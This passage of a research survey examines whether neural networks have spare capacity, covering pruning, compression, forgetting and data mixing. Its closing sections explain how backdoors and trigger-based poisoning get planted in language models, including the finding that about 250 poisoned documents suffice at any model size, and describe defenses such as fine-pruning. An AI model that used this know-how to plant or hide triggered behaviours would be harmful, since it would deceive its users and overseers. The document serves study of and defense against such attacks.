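Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with billions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by taking a random walk around the trained weights. They multiply the average increase in loss along the walk by a constant. Urdshals and colleagues set this constant to 30, so an average increase of 2 gives an estimate of 60. At that setting, the estimate is more useful for comparing saved versions of a model than for counting the weights in use.

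The researchers applied the method to Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at several points in training. The estimates mostly rose during training. They also recorded the fewest different values the weights could be rounded to without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over a large part of each model's training, this number grew almost exactly in line with the estimate. Longer training therefore seems to leave less room for rounding, at least within one model.

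The study follows each model through training and does not test whether λ/d falls with size. Its estimates are also hard to compare across sizes because the walks used different settings. The step size ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, and walks for models with at least 1 billion weights had 100 steps instead of 200. A shorter walk with smaller steps may stay closer to the trained weights, which would lower the estimate for large models. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to such settings and may be systematically wrong.

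A third measure, the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, concerns changes to a network and not the network itself. The weights may move only according to

w = w₀ + Pu

where w₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed matrix, and u is a short list of adjustable numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of u that allows fine-tuning to reach a chosen level of performance. Urdshals and colleagues cite an earlier result in which 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to reach 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning.

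A figure for one model cannot show a trend with size. The figure also has the same limitation as LoRA's low-rank updates, since each of the 200 numbers can change all 335 million weights, including those the model already uses. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how this measure relates to the effective dimension of the pretrained model.

### Repair after the same damage

A larger network might also tolerate compression better because its remaining parts can make up for what is missing. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite for one ability in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights.

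The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A small set of attention heads, called retrieval heads, finds the right name and raises its logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower that logit. The researchers measured the margin by which the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. They then silenced retrieval heads and split the effect into parts:

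harm = damage − release − backup − normalization

The damage is what the silenced heads had directly contributed to the margin. Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads reduce the margin, and backup is the net change in what all other heads and neurons contribute. Normalization corrects for how the model rescales its internal numbers before the output. The harm is the part of the damage that still reaches the output.

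Silencing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal damage of 0.5 logits. The smallest model repaired all of it and ended with a margin 0.05 above the original. In the largest, 0.38 logits of the damage remained, or about three quarters.

They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new sentences, with damage of about 0.8 logits.

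| Model | Damage | Release | Backup | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, but repair dropped abruptly to less than half in the three larger ones. Among the smaller models, the 410-million-parameter one relied mostly on release and the next two mostly on backup.

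Larger models still had useful backups. When the researchers prevented selected heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from adjusting, harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. The adjustment involved 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some adjustments in larger models may cancel one another, but they did not test this.

Rounding retrieval heads to 4 bits gave a similar result. The share of the damage that reached the output was 55 percent in the smallest Pythia model and 91 percent in the largest, though it did not rise steadily in between. In the OPT family, the share was 41 percent at 125 million weights and 98 percent at 6.7 billion. Silencing half of all eligible heads at random produced no steady trend with size.

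These results do not show that small models have more unused capacity. Much of the repair in the smallest model came from copy-suppression heads that were already active and began to suppress the right answer less. The results are also compatible with the pruning experiments, in which LLaMA-65B lost less accuracy than LLaMA-7B when each lost half its weights, because Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of damage, and deleting the same share of weights may damage a larger model less.

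The harm was small in absolute terms. The undamaged 12-billion-parameter model scored the right name 4.3 logits above the wrong one, so losing 0.38 cut the margin by about 9 percent and would rarely change the answer. The study covers one circuit and one task built from sentence templates, so other abilities may recover differently.

### Pruning laws

Two sets of researchers have tried to predict the damage from pruning with a formula. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted

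score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

where r is the share of the model removed, α controls how quickly the score falls, and P₀ is a constant that corrects the starting level. They tested ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion weights, using three pruning methods that remove single weights, whole layers, or part of each layer's width.

Five of the models belong to the OPT family and have similar designs, so they can be compared by size. The table shows what share of its original average score each model keeps, according to its fitted curve.

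| Model | 30% removed | 50% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 64% | 58% | 46% |
| OPT-2.7B | 75% | 67% | 51% |
| OPT-6.7B | 69% | 65% | 55% |
| OPT-13B | 75% | 67% | 47% |
| OPT-30B | 82% | 69% | 42% |

The 30-billion model keeps the largest share of its score under light pruning and the smallest under heavy pruning. This may explain why Sengupta and colleagues say in their results that larger models tolerate pruning better, but write in their conclusion that sensitivity to pruning increases with scale. Heavy pruning brings all the models' scores close to what guessing would give, so a model that starts with a higher score loses more.

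The LLaMA models do not show the same advantage for size. With 30 percent removed, the fitted curves have the 7-billion-parameter model keeping 73 percent of its original score and the 13-billion one keeping 64 percent. The fits are also rough. The curve for OPT-1.3B has a P₀ of 0.70, which implies that the model would lose 30 percent of its score with nothing removed. Each curve also combines all three pruning methods, which damage models in very different ways.

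Models of similar size can differ more than models of different sizes. With 30 percent of the model removed, LLaMA-3.2-3B keeps 45 percent of its score, while OPT-2.7B keeps 75 percent. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that efficient small models have less redundant capacity. Developers also tend to train newer models of this size on much more text per weight, which could also reduce redundancy.

The type of test makes a large difference too. In the curves that combine all models, removing half of a model leaves 82 percent of its score on reasoning tests but only 27 percent on questions about a passage. However, the reasoning tests are multiple choice. A badly damaged model can still score well above zero by guessing, so it is hard to tell how much reasoning ability survived.

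Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, used the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy, which avoids this problem. For mathematics and programming, their formula is

increase in loss = A × ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ

where d is the share of weights that remain and γ is a fitted constant. A is the damage from deleting 30 percent of the weights. If γ is 2, deleting 15 percent does a quarter as much damage. The researchers predict A from the model's number of weights, the number of tokens it was trained on and its loss before pruning.

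They fitted the formula to Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, each saved at three points in training. Because size and training length vary independently across these models, their effects can be separated. In a related calculation for each pruning level, including size and training length reduced the average prediction error from 0.41 to 0.25 for mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.29 for programming. It raised the error from 0.50 to 0.81 for question answering, where pruning sometimes improved the loss.

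The relation with size did not carry over to larger models. For Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, Cheng and colleagues predicted damage more accurately from the median in the smaller models than from size and training length. In one test of the 6.9-billion model, the median was off by 0.05 for mathematics, compared with 0.23 for the prediction that used the model's own details. Coefficients fitted to Pythia also failed on another family, OLMo-2, until the researchers re-estimated them. A trend measured in small models is therefore weak evidence of how much a far larger one could lose.

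### The amount of training data per weight

A problem with most of these comparisons is that the larger networks received less training data per weight. Schoots and colleagues trained their fully connected networks on the same 55,000 images at every width, which is about 0.21 images per weight at the standard width and 0.03 at five times that width. Maddox and colleagues also used the same photographs for every network. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the 12-billion-weight model had about a 29th as much text per weight as the 410-million-weight one.

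With a fixed amount of data, the spare share can rise as a network grows because there is less to learn per weight. Maddox and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. If a model has k weights and n training examples, with n smaller than k, the data leave the weights undetermined in at least k − n directions. With 500 examples, at least half the directions are undetermined in a model with 1,000 weights, and at least 95 percent in a model with 10,000. The proof does not apply when there are more examples than weights, and language models usually train on many more tokens than they have weights.

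This problem makes it unclear whether the rising removable share in the fully connected networks comes from their size or from the shortage of data. It casts less doubt on the finding that larger Pythia models repair less damage, because if light training leaves more spare capacity, it should have helped the larger models.

Sengupta and colleagues do not control for training length. Cheng and colleagues' set of models lets them estimate the effect of size separately from that of training text, but only over a narrow range of sizes. Merging experiments do not settle whether larger networks have proportionally more to spare either, since instruction training affected the results more than size did.

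Developers who want the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation increase the number of weights and the amount of training text roughly in proportion. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) argues that the compressed size of models trained this way grows more slowly than the amount of training text. If so, it would also grow more slowly than the number of weights. Larger models would then need fewer bits per weight, and a larger share of their capacity would be spare.

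Part of the argument again relies on curvature, because rounding should do less damage in larger models if the eigenvalues of the Hessian shrink quickly enough from largest to smallest. The measured eigenvalues did, although some were negative, which the theory does not allow. This is the clearest support for the view that larger models have proportionally more to spare at a constant ratio, but it is a theoretical argument about compression, and no one has confirmed it by pruning such models. The formulas for rounding damage also give conflicting results at a constant ratio, with one predicting no change as models grow and the other predicting more damage.

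Whether larger models have proportionally more unused capacity depends largely on how much new information each training token adds. Suppose a model can store 2 bits per weight and trains on 20 tokens per weight. If each token adds an average of 0.05 bits to the weights, the model stores 1 bit per weight and is half full, whatever its size. If the average falls to 0.03 bits in a larger model because more of the text repeats what the model has already stored, the larger model is only 30 percent full. The average could instead stay constant or rise if larger models can learn rare details that smaller ones miss. Finding out which happens would require measuring how much information ordinary training text adds to the weights, which storage tests with random data do not do.

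In released models, the trend may come from differences in training rather than from size itself. Developers train small models on far more text per weight than large ones. If training on more text per weight uses up spare capacity, the larger of two released models will often have a larger share left, even if the shares would have been equal with equal text per weight.

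## How training divides limited capacity among what it is shown

Each training step changes the weights to lower the loss on the current batch of text, and no separate step decides what the model should store. Material that comes up often or helps with many predictions therefore has the most influence. If a model can't store everything in its training text, it usually leaves out rare material, even when that material would take up little space.

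### A capacity budget

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a rule. Suppose a text states many unrelated facts, and each comes up on a share p of all tokens. Every bit that a model stores about these facts then lowers its average loss by p bits per token, until it has stored them all. A model with limited capacity therefore reaches the lowest loss by storing the information that lowers loss the most per bit.

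Suppose a model's training text contains three kinds of material. The last column of the table shows how many bits of loss the model saves per billion tokens for each bit it stores.

| Material | Number of items | Bits to store each | Uses of each per billion tokens | Bits saved per use | Saving per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language rules | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Well-known facts | 5 million | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
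| Obscure facts | 20 million | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Storing everything would take 260 million bits. A model that can hold 40 million bits minimizes its loss by storing all the rules, which take 10 million bits, and 3 million of the well-known facts. This lowers its loss by 1.3 bits per token. Storing 3 million obscure facts instead of the well-known ones would lower it by only 1.03 bits. The obscure facts get no space until the capacity exceeds 60 million bits.

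Now suppose someone deletes 19 of every 20 obscure facts from the text and repeats the remaining million 20 times as often. The amount of text about obscure facts stays the same, but their saving per stored bit rises from 1 to 20, above that of the well-known facts. The model stored none of the original 20 million obscure facts. It now stores all of the remaining million, which leaves room for a million fewer well-known facts.

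Morris and colleagues found that when all passages appear equally often in training, a full model divides its memorization about equally among them.

The rule assumes that training makes the best use of the available capacity and that different kinds of material share no information, but neither is exactly true in practice.

### Datasets that a model does not learn

Gu and colleagues tested the idea by mixing biographies of invented people, similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, into ordinary web text. They trained models with the same design as Pythia, usually on 32 billion tokens, and varied the share of tokens that came from the biographies (the mixing ratio).

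A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25 percent of its training data. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only when their share rose above 30 percent. For a model with 410 million weights, trained with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30 percent of the data but reached 80 percent when they made up 40 percent. With the share held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as models got larger, up to a critical size, then rose quickly to more than 60 percent.

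The models had enough capacity for the biographies. At about 50 bits each, 320,000 biographies come to 16 million bits, roughly a ninth of what 70 million weights can hold at 2 bits per weight. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that the model lowers its loss more by using that capacity for web text.

Too little repetition does not explain the result either. At a mixing ratio of 20 percent, the researchers extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy was still near zero, even with three times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li used to fill their models.

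The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with size. The loss on web text falls with a model's capacity M roughly as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. Each extra bit of capacity spent on web text therefore saves less as the model grows, and rarer facts become worth storing. A fact is worth storing if its frequency exceeds a threshold that follows

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

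Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. In a test with biographies of different frequencies, they measured 1.15, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar relation in published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, although the slope differed between families.

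The same kind of threshold appeared for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. The facts and skills in a real collection differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model's overall score on the collection may rise gradually even if each item has its own threshold.

Discarding data can help in practice. A 410-million-weight model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30 percent of its training data. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56 percent of the biographies, accuracy rose to about 40 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, each biography came up too rarely for the model to learn it, and accuracy was near zero.

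Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, obtained a similar gain on Wikipedia text. They limited the number of facts in the training data and made the facts appear at more even rates. A model with 110 million weights then memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the full text.

Ye and colleagues also found that when the training data contain more facts than a model can hold, the model learns fewer than its capacity allows, and that this gets worse when some facts appear more often than others. Basareh and colleagues found that capacity scaled similarly whether or not facts appeared equally often. These results may be compatible, because Basareh and colleagues looked for networks just large enough to store every fact.

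Uneven frequencies can even help when training is short. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that a model's loss on biographies stays flat before it learns anything about individual people. During this phase, its attention heads learn to carry information about a person's name to where the model uses it. Showing the model some people's biographies more often than others shortens this phase, but the model then takes longer to learn about the rest.

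### Junk data

Unhelpful text can also reduce what a model stores even when that text takes up no capacity itself. Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of their training tokens from useful biographies, showing each fact 100 times, and the rest from biographies of 100 million other invented people. The models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the unhelpful biographies.

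The junk cannot have filled the models. Each of the 100 million people appeared at most about 0.2 times on average, so the models learned almost nothing about them. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning, and more repetition reduced it:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Useful information stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less |
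| 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less |

Junk data about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. At about 50 bits per person, storing it would take only about 50,000 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li prevented most of the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia. With 100 exposures, the models then stored half as much as they did without junk. With 300 exposures, they stored as much as models trained without junk did with 100. Nothing in the training data explained what the token meant, so the models must have learned that it marked facts worth storing.

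In these experiments, 1,000 exposures restored most of the useful storage even though only an eighth of the text was useful. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, about 3,000 exposures had almost no effect at a mixing ratio of 20 percent. This is probably because a small model can always use more capacity to learn patterns in web text, whereas the random junk contained almost nothing the model could learn.

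In both cases, the models failed to learn facts they had the capacity to store, so a gap in a model's knowledge is poor evidence that the model has no unused capacity.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Later training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks tend to lose old abilities quickly and drastically when they train on something new. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed severe forgetting after even a little training on new data. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), researchers in the 1980s had expected only mild forgetting, because the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks might mostly cancel out.

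A network that forgets an old task while learning a new one usually has enough capacity for both. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if training alternates between them. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and its weights are 1 and 1. The new task is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on the new task alone changes only w₁, because x₂ is 0. w₁ moves to 3, and the model then outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would find them.

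Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, examined when a shortage of capacity does cause forgetting. They fine-tuned models with the formula

total loss = loss on the new text + λ × change in predictions on old text

where λ sets how strongly training protects the old predictions. The original pretraining text is unnecessary, because a language model can generate similar text itself. A model with 2 million weights learned four simple tasks, such as adding and sorting digits, one after another. Without any reminder of the old tasks, it lost them. When it also trained on old examples that it had generated itself, it lost none.

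The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on Spanish and measured how their English changed. One, with 20 training tokens per parameter, improved its Spanish without losing any English. The other, with 6 million parameters and 17,000 training tokens per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

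This is a fairly direct test of room to learn, because it measures how much a model can learn while training holds its old predictions in place. But it does not measure that room in bits, and most of the models had at most 46 million weights. The amount forgotten is also not a pure measure of capacity, because models with the same initial loss forgot less if they had been pretrained at a high learning rate and then fine-tuned at a low one.

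The timing of forgetting often suggests a cause other than lack of space. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new invented people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The little it had learned by then could hardly have needed all the space that the old facts occupied. Adding old biographies to the training text helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

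### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues described a case in which a model recovers old facts without seeing them again. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each type of fact, such as hometown, they split the possible answers in half, then drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. After the model had learned all of these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

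Recall of group A collapsed well before the model learned the new facts. As it learned them, recall of group A partly returned, then slowly declined again. Group B did not go through the same collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Sentences about hometowns have similar wording, so the network's internal representations of them share a large component. At the start of fine-tuning, the model gives too little probability to group B's half of the answers for every new person. Raising the scores of that whole half lowers the loss fastest, but the shared component means that this also affects questions about group A.

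For example, suppose the right answer for someone in group A is Boston, with a score of 5, and the best answer in the other half is Denver, with a score of 1. If the shift adds 6 to the score of every answer in Denver's half, Denver wins 7 to 5. If Boston still has the highest score in its own half, removing the shift makes it the winner again.

The shift develops faster than the model learns individual facts because all the new facts contribute to it. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues write the movement of the old representations as

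rate of change ≈ −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

where α is the overlap between the representations of different facts. The error on a single new fact affects that fact's own representation with a weight of only 1 divided by the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, these weights are 0.5 and about 0.008.

The return of the old facts depends on normalization, a step that rescales each list of numbers to a fixed length. If the part specific to a fact has length 1 and a perpendicular shared shift has length 3, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 0.32. Shrinking it helps at first, because the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift weakens them, so training reduces the shift and the old facts about group A reappear. When the researchers removed normalization from the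 simplified model, the old facts collapsed but never returned.

Changes specific to each old fact build up more slowly and cause the final decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the answer scores of group A, the transformer's collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about 1 billion weights, on 422 facts it could already recall. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with random employers and birthplaces or on real products whose manufacturers it could not identify. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases, but it recovered only with training on the invented people. They suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model does to its carmaker, so the shared shift remains useful and training never reverses it. The two sets of facts also differ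 in other ways, so this explanation is less certain than the collapse.

The researchers tested whether the old facts were still in the weights by editing the task vector. They removed the direction with the largest singular value from the change to each matrix in the model's layers. This largely undid the collapse. When the model had been trained on products, the removal restored most of the old facts that further training had not brought back. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

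The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so part of its effect might come from undoing the fine-tuning. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more of the old facts than an unedited version that was equally accurate on the new ones.

### Displaced knowledge and knowledge out of reach

Knowledge is displaced if training has overwritten the information in the weights, and out of reach if the information is still there but the model no longer uses it to answer. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because knowledge that is out of reach still takes up some of the model's capacity, while displaced knowledge no longer takes up any.

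Researchers can use arbitrary facts to test whether training has erased knowledge or only made it inaccessible, because a model that has lost such facts cannot infer them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then about 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. At the end of the new training, they briefly trained the model on half of the old questions. It then answered about 96 percent of the other half correctly, so most of the facts must have remained in the weights.

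Recovery of an ability is harder to interpret when the model could have relearned it. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that changed how it described itself, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100 percent to zero. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent. The old safety training may have survived, but ten examples might also be enough to teach a behavior as general as refusing.

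Trivedi and Melwani report a similar case in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), where an image classifier learned ten tasks one after another. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8 percent to zero, but training a new output layer, with the rest of the network frozen, raised it to 41.5 percent. The features of a network trained only on the later tasks might have worked nearly as well, but they did not test one. Output layers attached to the network's early layers reached 67 percent, more than the original accuracy, so later training had probably taught the network something useful for the first task.

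A dormant behavior can be inaccessible in the same way, so it may still be in the network even if its trigger stops working after further training.

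## Whether hidden behaviors depend on spare capacity

To hold a backdoor, a network has to learn an extra behavior without getting noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks. In practice, this seems to take so little capacity that even a nearly full network would have enough, though a network with none to spare might be safe from hidden behaviors.

### Neurons that respond only to a trigger

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) inferred from the success of backdoors in *Fine-Pruning* that neural networks have "spare learning capacity". They reproduced three known backdoors, triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses in a face recognition network, a noise pattern in a spoken digit network, and a sticky note on the sign in a traffic sign network. The face network identified anyone wearing the sunglasses as the same person, but it still recognized 97.8 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. In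 the face and speech networks, as in earlier work on traffic signs, the trigger activated neurons that were dormant on inputs without it.

This suggested a defense that works without knowing the trigger:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average output.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then test the network's accuracy on clean inputs.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls past a set limit.

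Liu and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of each network and saw roughly three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next ones responded only to the trigger, so the backdoor stopped working while accuracy stayed high. After that, the procedure removed neurons the network used to process clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall. The backdoors failed once 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been removed. The first phase is the clearest sign of unused capacity, because those neurons were idle even after the network had learned the backdoor.

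A hidden behavior can share neurons with ordinary abilities, in which case deleting the neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs does little to remove it. Liu and colleagues therefore followed pruning with a short round of fine-tuning on clean data, which changes the neurons that clean inputs activate. Fine-tuning alone can leave intact the neurons that pruning removes, because if a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, its weights don't affect the loss on those inputs and training doesn't change them.

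The table shows how often each backdoor worked under each defense, except for traffic signs, where it shows how much the trigger reduced accuracy as a share of accuracy on clean inputs. When pruning was the only defense, it stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4 percent.

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
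| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor, which does not fit the explanation well, because at least some of the weights behind that backdoor must also have affected clean inputs.

A successful backdoor shows that a network had room to learn something new without losing accuracy, but not how much room it had, or that any neurons would have been idle without the backdoor. The evidence comes from convolutional image and speech networks. In a language model that represents features in superposition, low activation is a poorer guide to which neurons can be safely deleted.

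### When a classifier has no room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum make the link between backdoors and capacity exact for classifiers that answer yes or no. Let h* be the classifier that labels ordinary data correctly, and let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from. The memorization capacity from the first section is then the largest k for which some k separate groups of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, meet one condition: for every list of labels b₁ to bₖ, each +1 or −1, H contains a classifier h such that

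h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[h(x) = h*(x)] = 1

where the probability is over ordinary data.

For a linear classifier with d inputs whose ordinary data fill only s dimensions, this capacity is at least d − s. In the first section's example, d is 10 and s is 3, so there is room for at least seven backdoors. Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs lie between −10 and 10. Changing x₄ from 0 to 1 then makes the classifier output yes for any of them if w₄ = 100, and no if w₄ = −100. The other six unused weights can do the same for their own inputs, so all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of outputs are possible.

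Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant k backdoors at once if the capacity is at least k, and that no backdoor can succeed if the capacity is zero. For these results, they count only groups of inputs that the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to ordinary examples. They also assume that training finds a classifier that makes no errors on its training data.

The capacity can be zero when ordinary data determine the classifier completely. Suppose each input is a point in a disc, and the correct rule is to answer yes on one side of a line through the center. Ordinary data can fall anywhere in the disc, and training can choose only among straight lines through the center. Turning the line by one degree changes the answer in two wedges, which together make up 1/180 of the disc. Some ordinary data fall in those wedges, so the new line makes mistakes. Only the correct line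 makes none, so fitting the ordinary data also fixes how everything else is labeled. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers whose data fill a convex region.

Covering every region with data is not always enough. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the classifier may switch between yes and no up to d times as the number increases. If the correct rule needs s switches, the memorization capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. This is because the classifier can use two extra switches to change its answer at a single point, and ordinary data have no chance of landing exactly on that point. If it may switch 10 times and needs only 4, it can make three such exceptions.

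Large neural networks are probably more like the second example, because they are flexible enough to treat one unusual input differently from its neighbors. The definition also requires perfect accuracy on ordinary data, which real networks don't achieve. If the data are spread evenly over the disc, turning the line by one degree lowers accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points, which a tester might accept. So a small backdoor could be possible in practice even where the theory gives a capacity of zero, though it would slightly reduce accuracy.

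### How much room a hidden behavior needs

Memorization capacity counts backdoors, but it doesn't give the number of weights or bits each one takes. The low-rank changes used in fine-tuning give a rough lower figure. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix consists of two lists of numbers, the first determining which inputs the change affects and the second determining what it adds to the output. If an input is perpendicular to the first list, the matrix gives the same output as before, so the change can affect some inputs and not others. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the two lists contain 8,192 numbers, about a millionth of the number of weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

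This is a calculation, not a measurement of a real backdoor. Ordinary inputs are rarely exactly perpendicular to any given direction, so the change would cause some interference, and a working behavior might need changes in several layers. The nearest measured case is the rank-1 adapter that Schulman and colleagues found sufficient for reinforcement learning. It covered the whole model rather than one matrix, and its 3 million weights were about 0.04 percent of the model's total. It also taught an ability that applied to every problem rather than a behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

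Counting bits gives an even smaller figure. Suppose a rule makes a model switch from English to German after a certain 10-token phrase. If each token is chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying the phrase takes about 156 bits, which is the storage capacity of about 80 weights at 2 bits per parameter. The model already knows German, so the rule only has to connect the phrase to an existing ability. A behavior that the model couldn't already perform would take more bits.

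On these figures, an almost full network could still have room for a change of this size. If 99.99 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity were in use, the remainder would equal the capacity of 800,000 weights, enough for nearly 100 rank-1 changes of 8,192 weights each. Even a full model could make room by losing something else. At 2 bits per parameter, 8,192 weights can store about as much as the facts about 320 of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and few tests would detect the loss of so little knowledge.

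A hidden behavior therefore doesn't depend on spare capacity if training favors it over other material. Whether it does depends on how often the behavior comes up and how much the loss falls when the network learns it.

### The number of poisoned documents

Larger models usually train on more text, so a fixed number of planted documents might affect them less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on about 10 or 40. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

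The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, above the increase of 50 that the researchers counted as success. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 percent for the smallest model.

The result also held for a different behavior and at a later stage of training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the number of planted examples largely determined whether the model learned to switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that these were simple backdoors with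 low-stakes effects. More complicated behaviors might need more examples.

Manoj and Blum's theory predicts part of this. In their proof, the number of planted examples that is enough to create a backdoor doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. But it grows with the classifier's flexibility, so the theory doesn't explain why larger models needed no more planted examples than smaller ones.

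The finding seems to conflict with the experiments in which models failed to learn rare facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. One possible reason is that the gibberish rule reduces loss far more for each bit it takes to store. In the largest model's training data, a planted document came up about once per billion tokens and contained an average of 650 tokens of gibberish. If learning to expect gibberish saves 5 bits on each of those tokens, one document saves 3,250 bits, or about 20 for each of the roughly 160 bits needed to store the rule. In the previous section's example, an equally rare fact saved only 1 bit per stored bit. The 5-bit figure is a guess, and the experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

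These results are weak evidence about whether a shortage of capacity could prevent a backdoor. The number of exposures was the limiting factor, and every model trained on enough of the planted documents learned the behavior. But the models trained from scratch had at most about 40 training tokens per parameter, far fewer than is typical of released models of their size. A more heavily trained model may have less spare capacity, although the estimates above suggest it would still have enough to learn a simple rule.

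### Survival through further training

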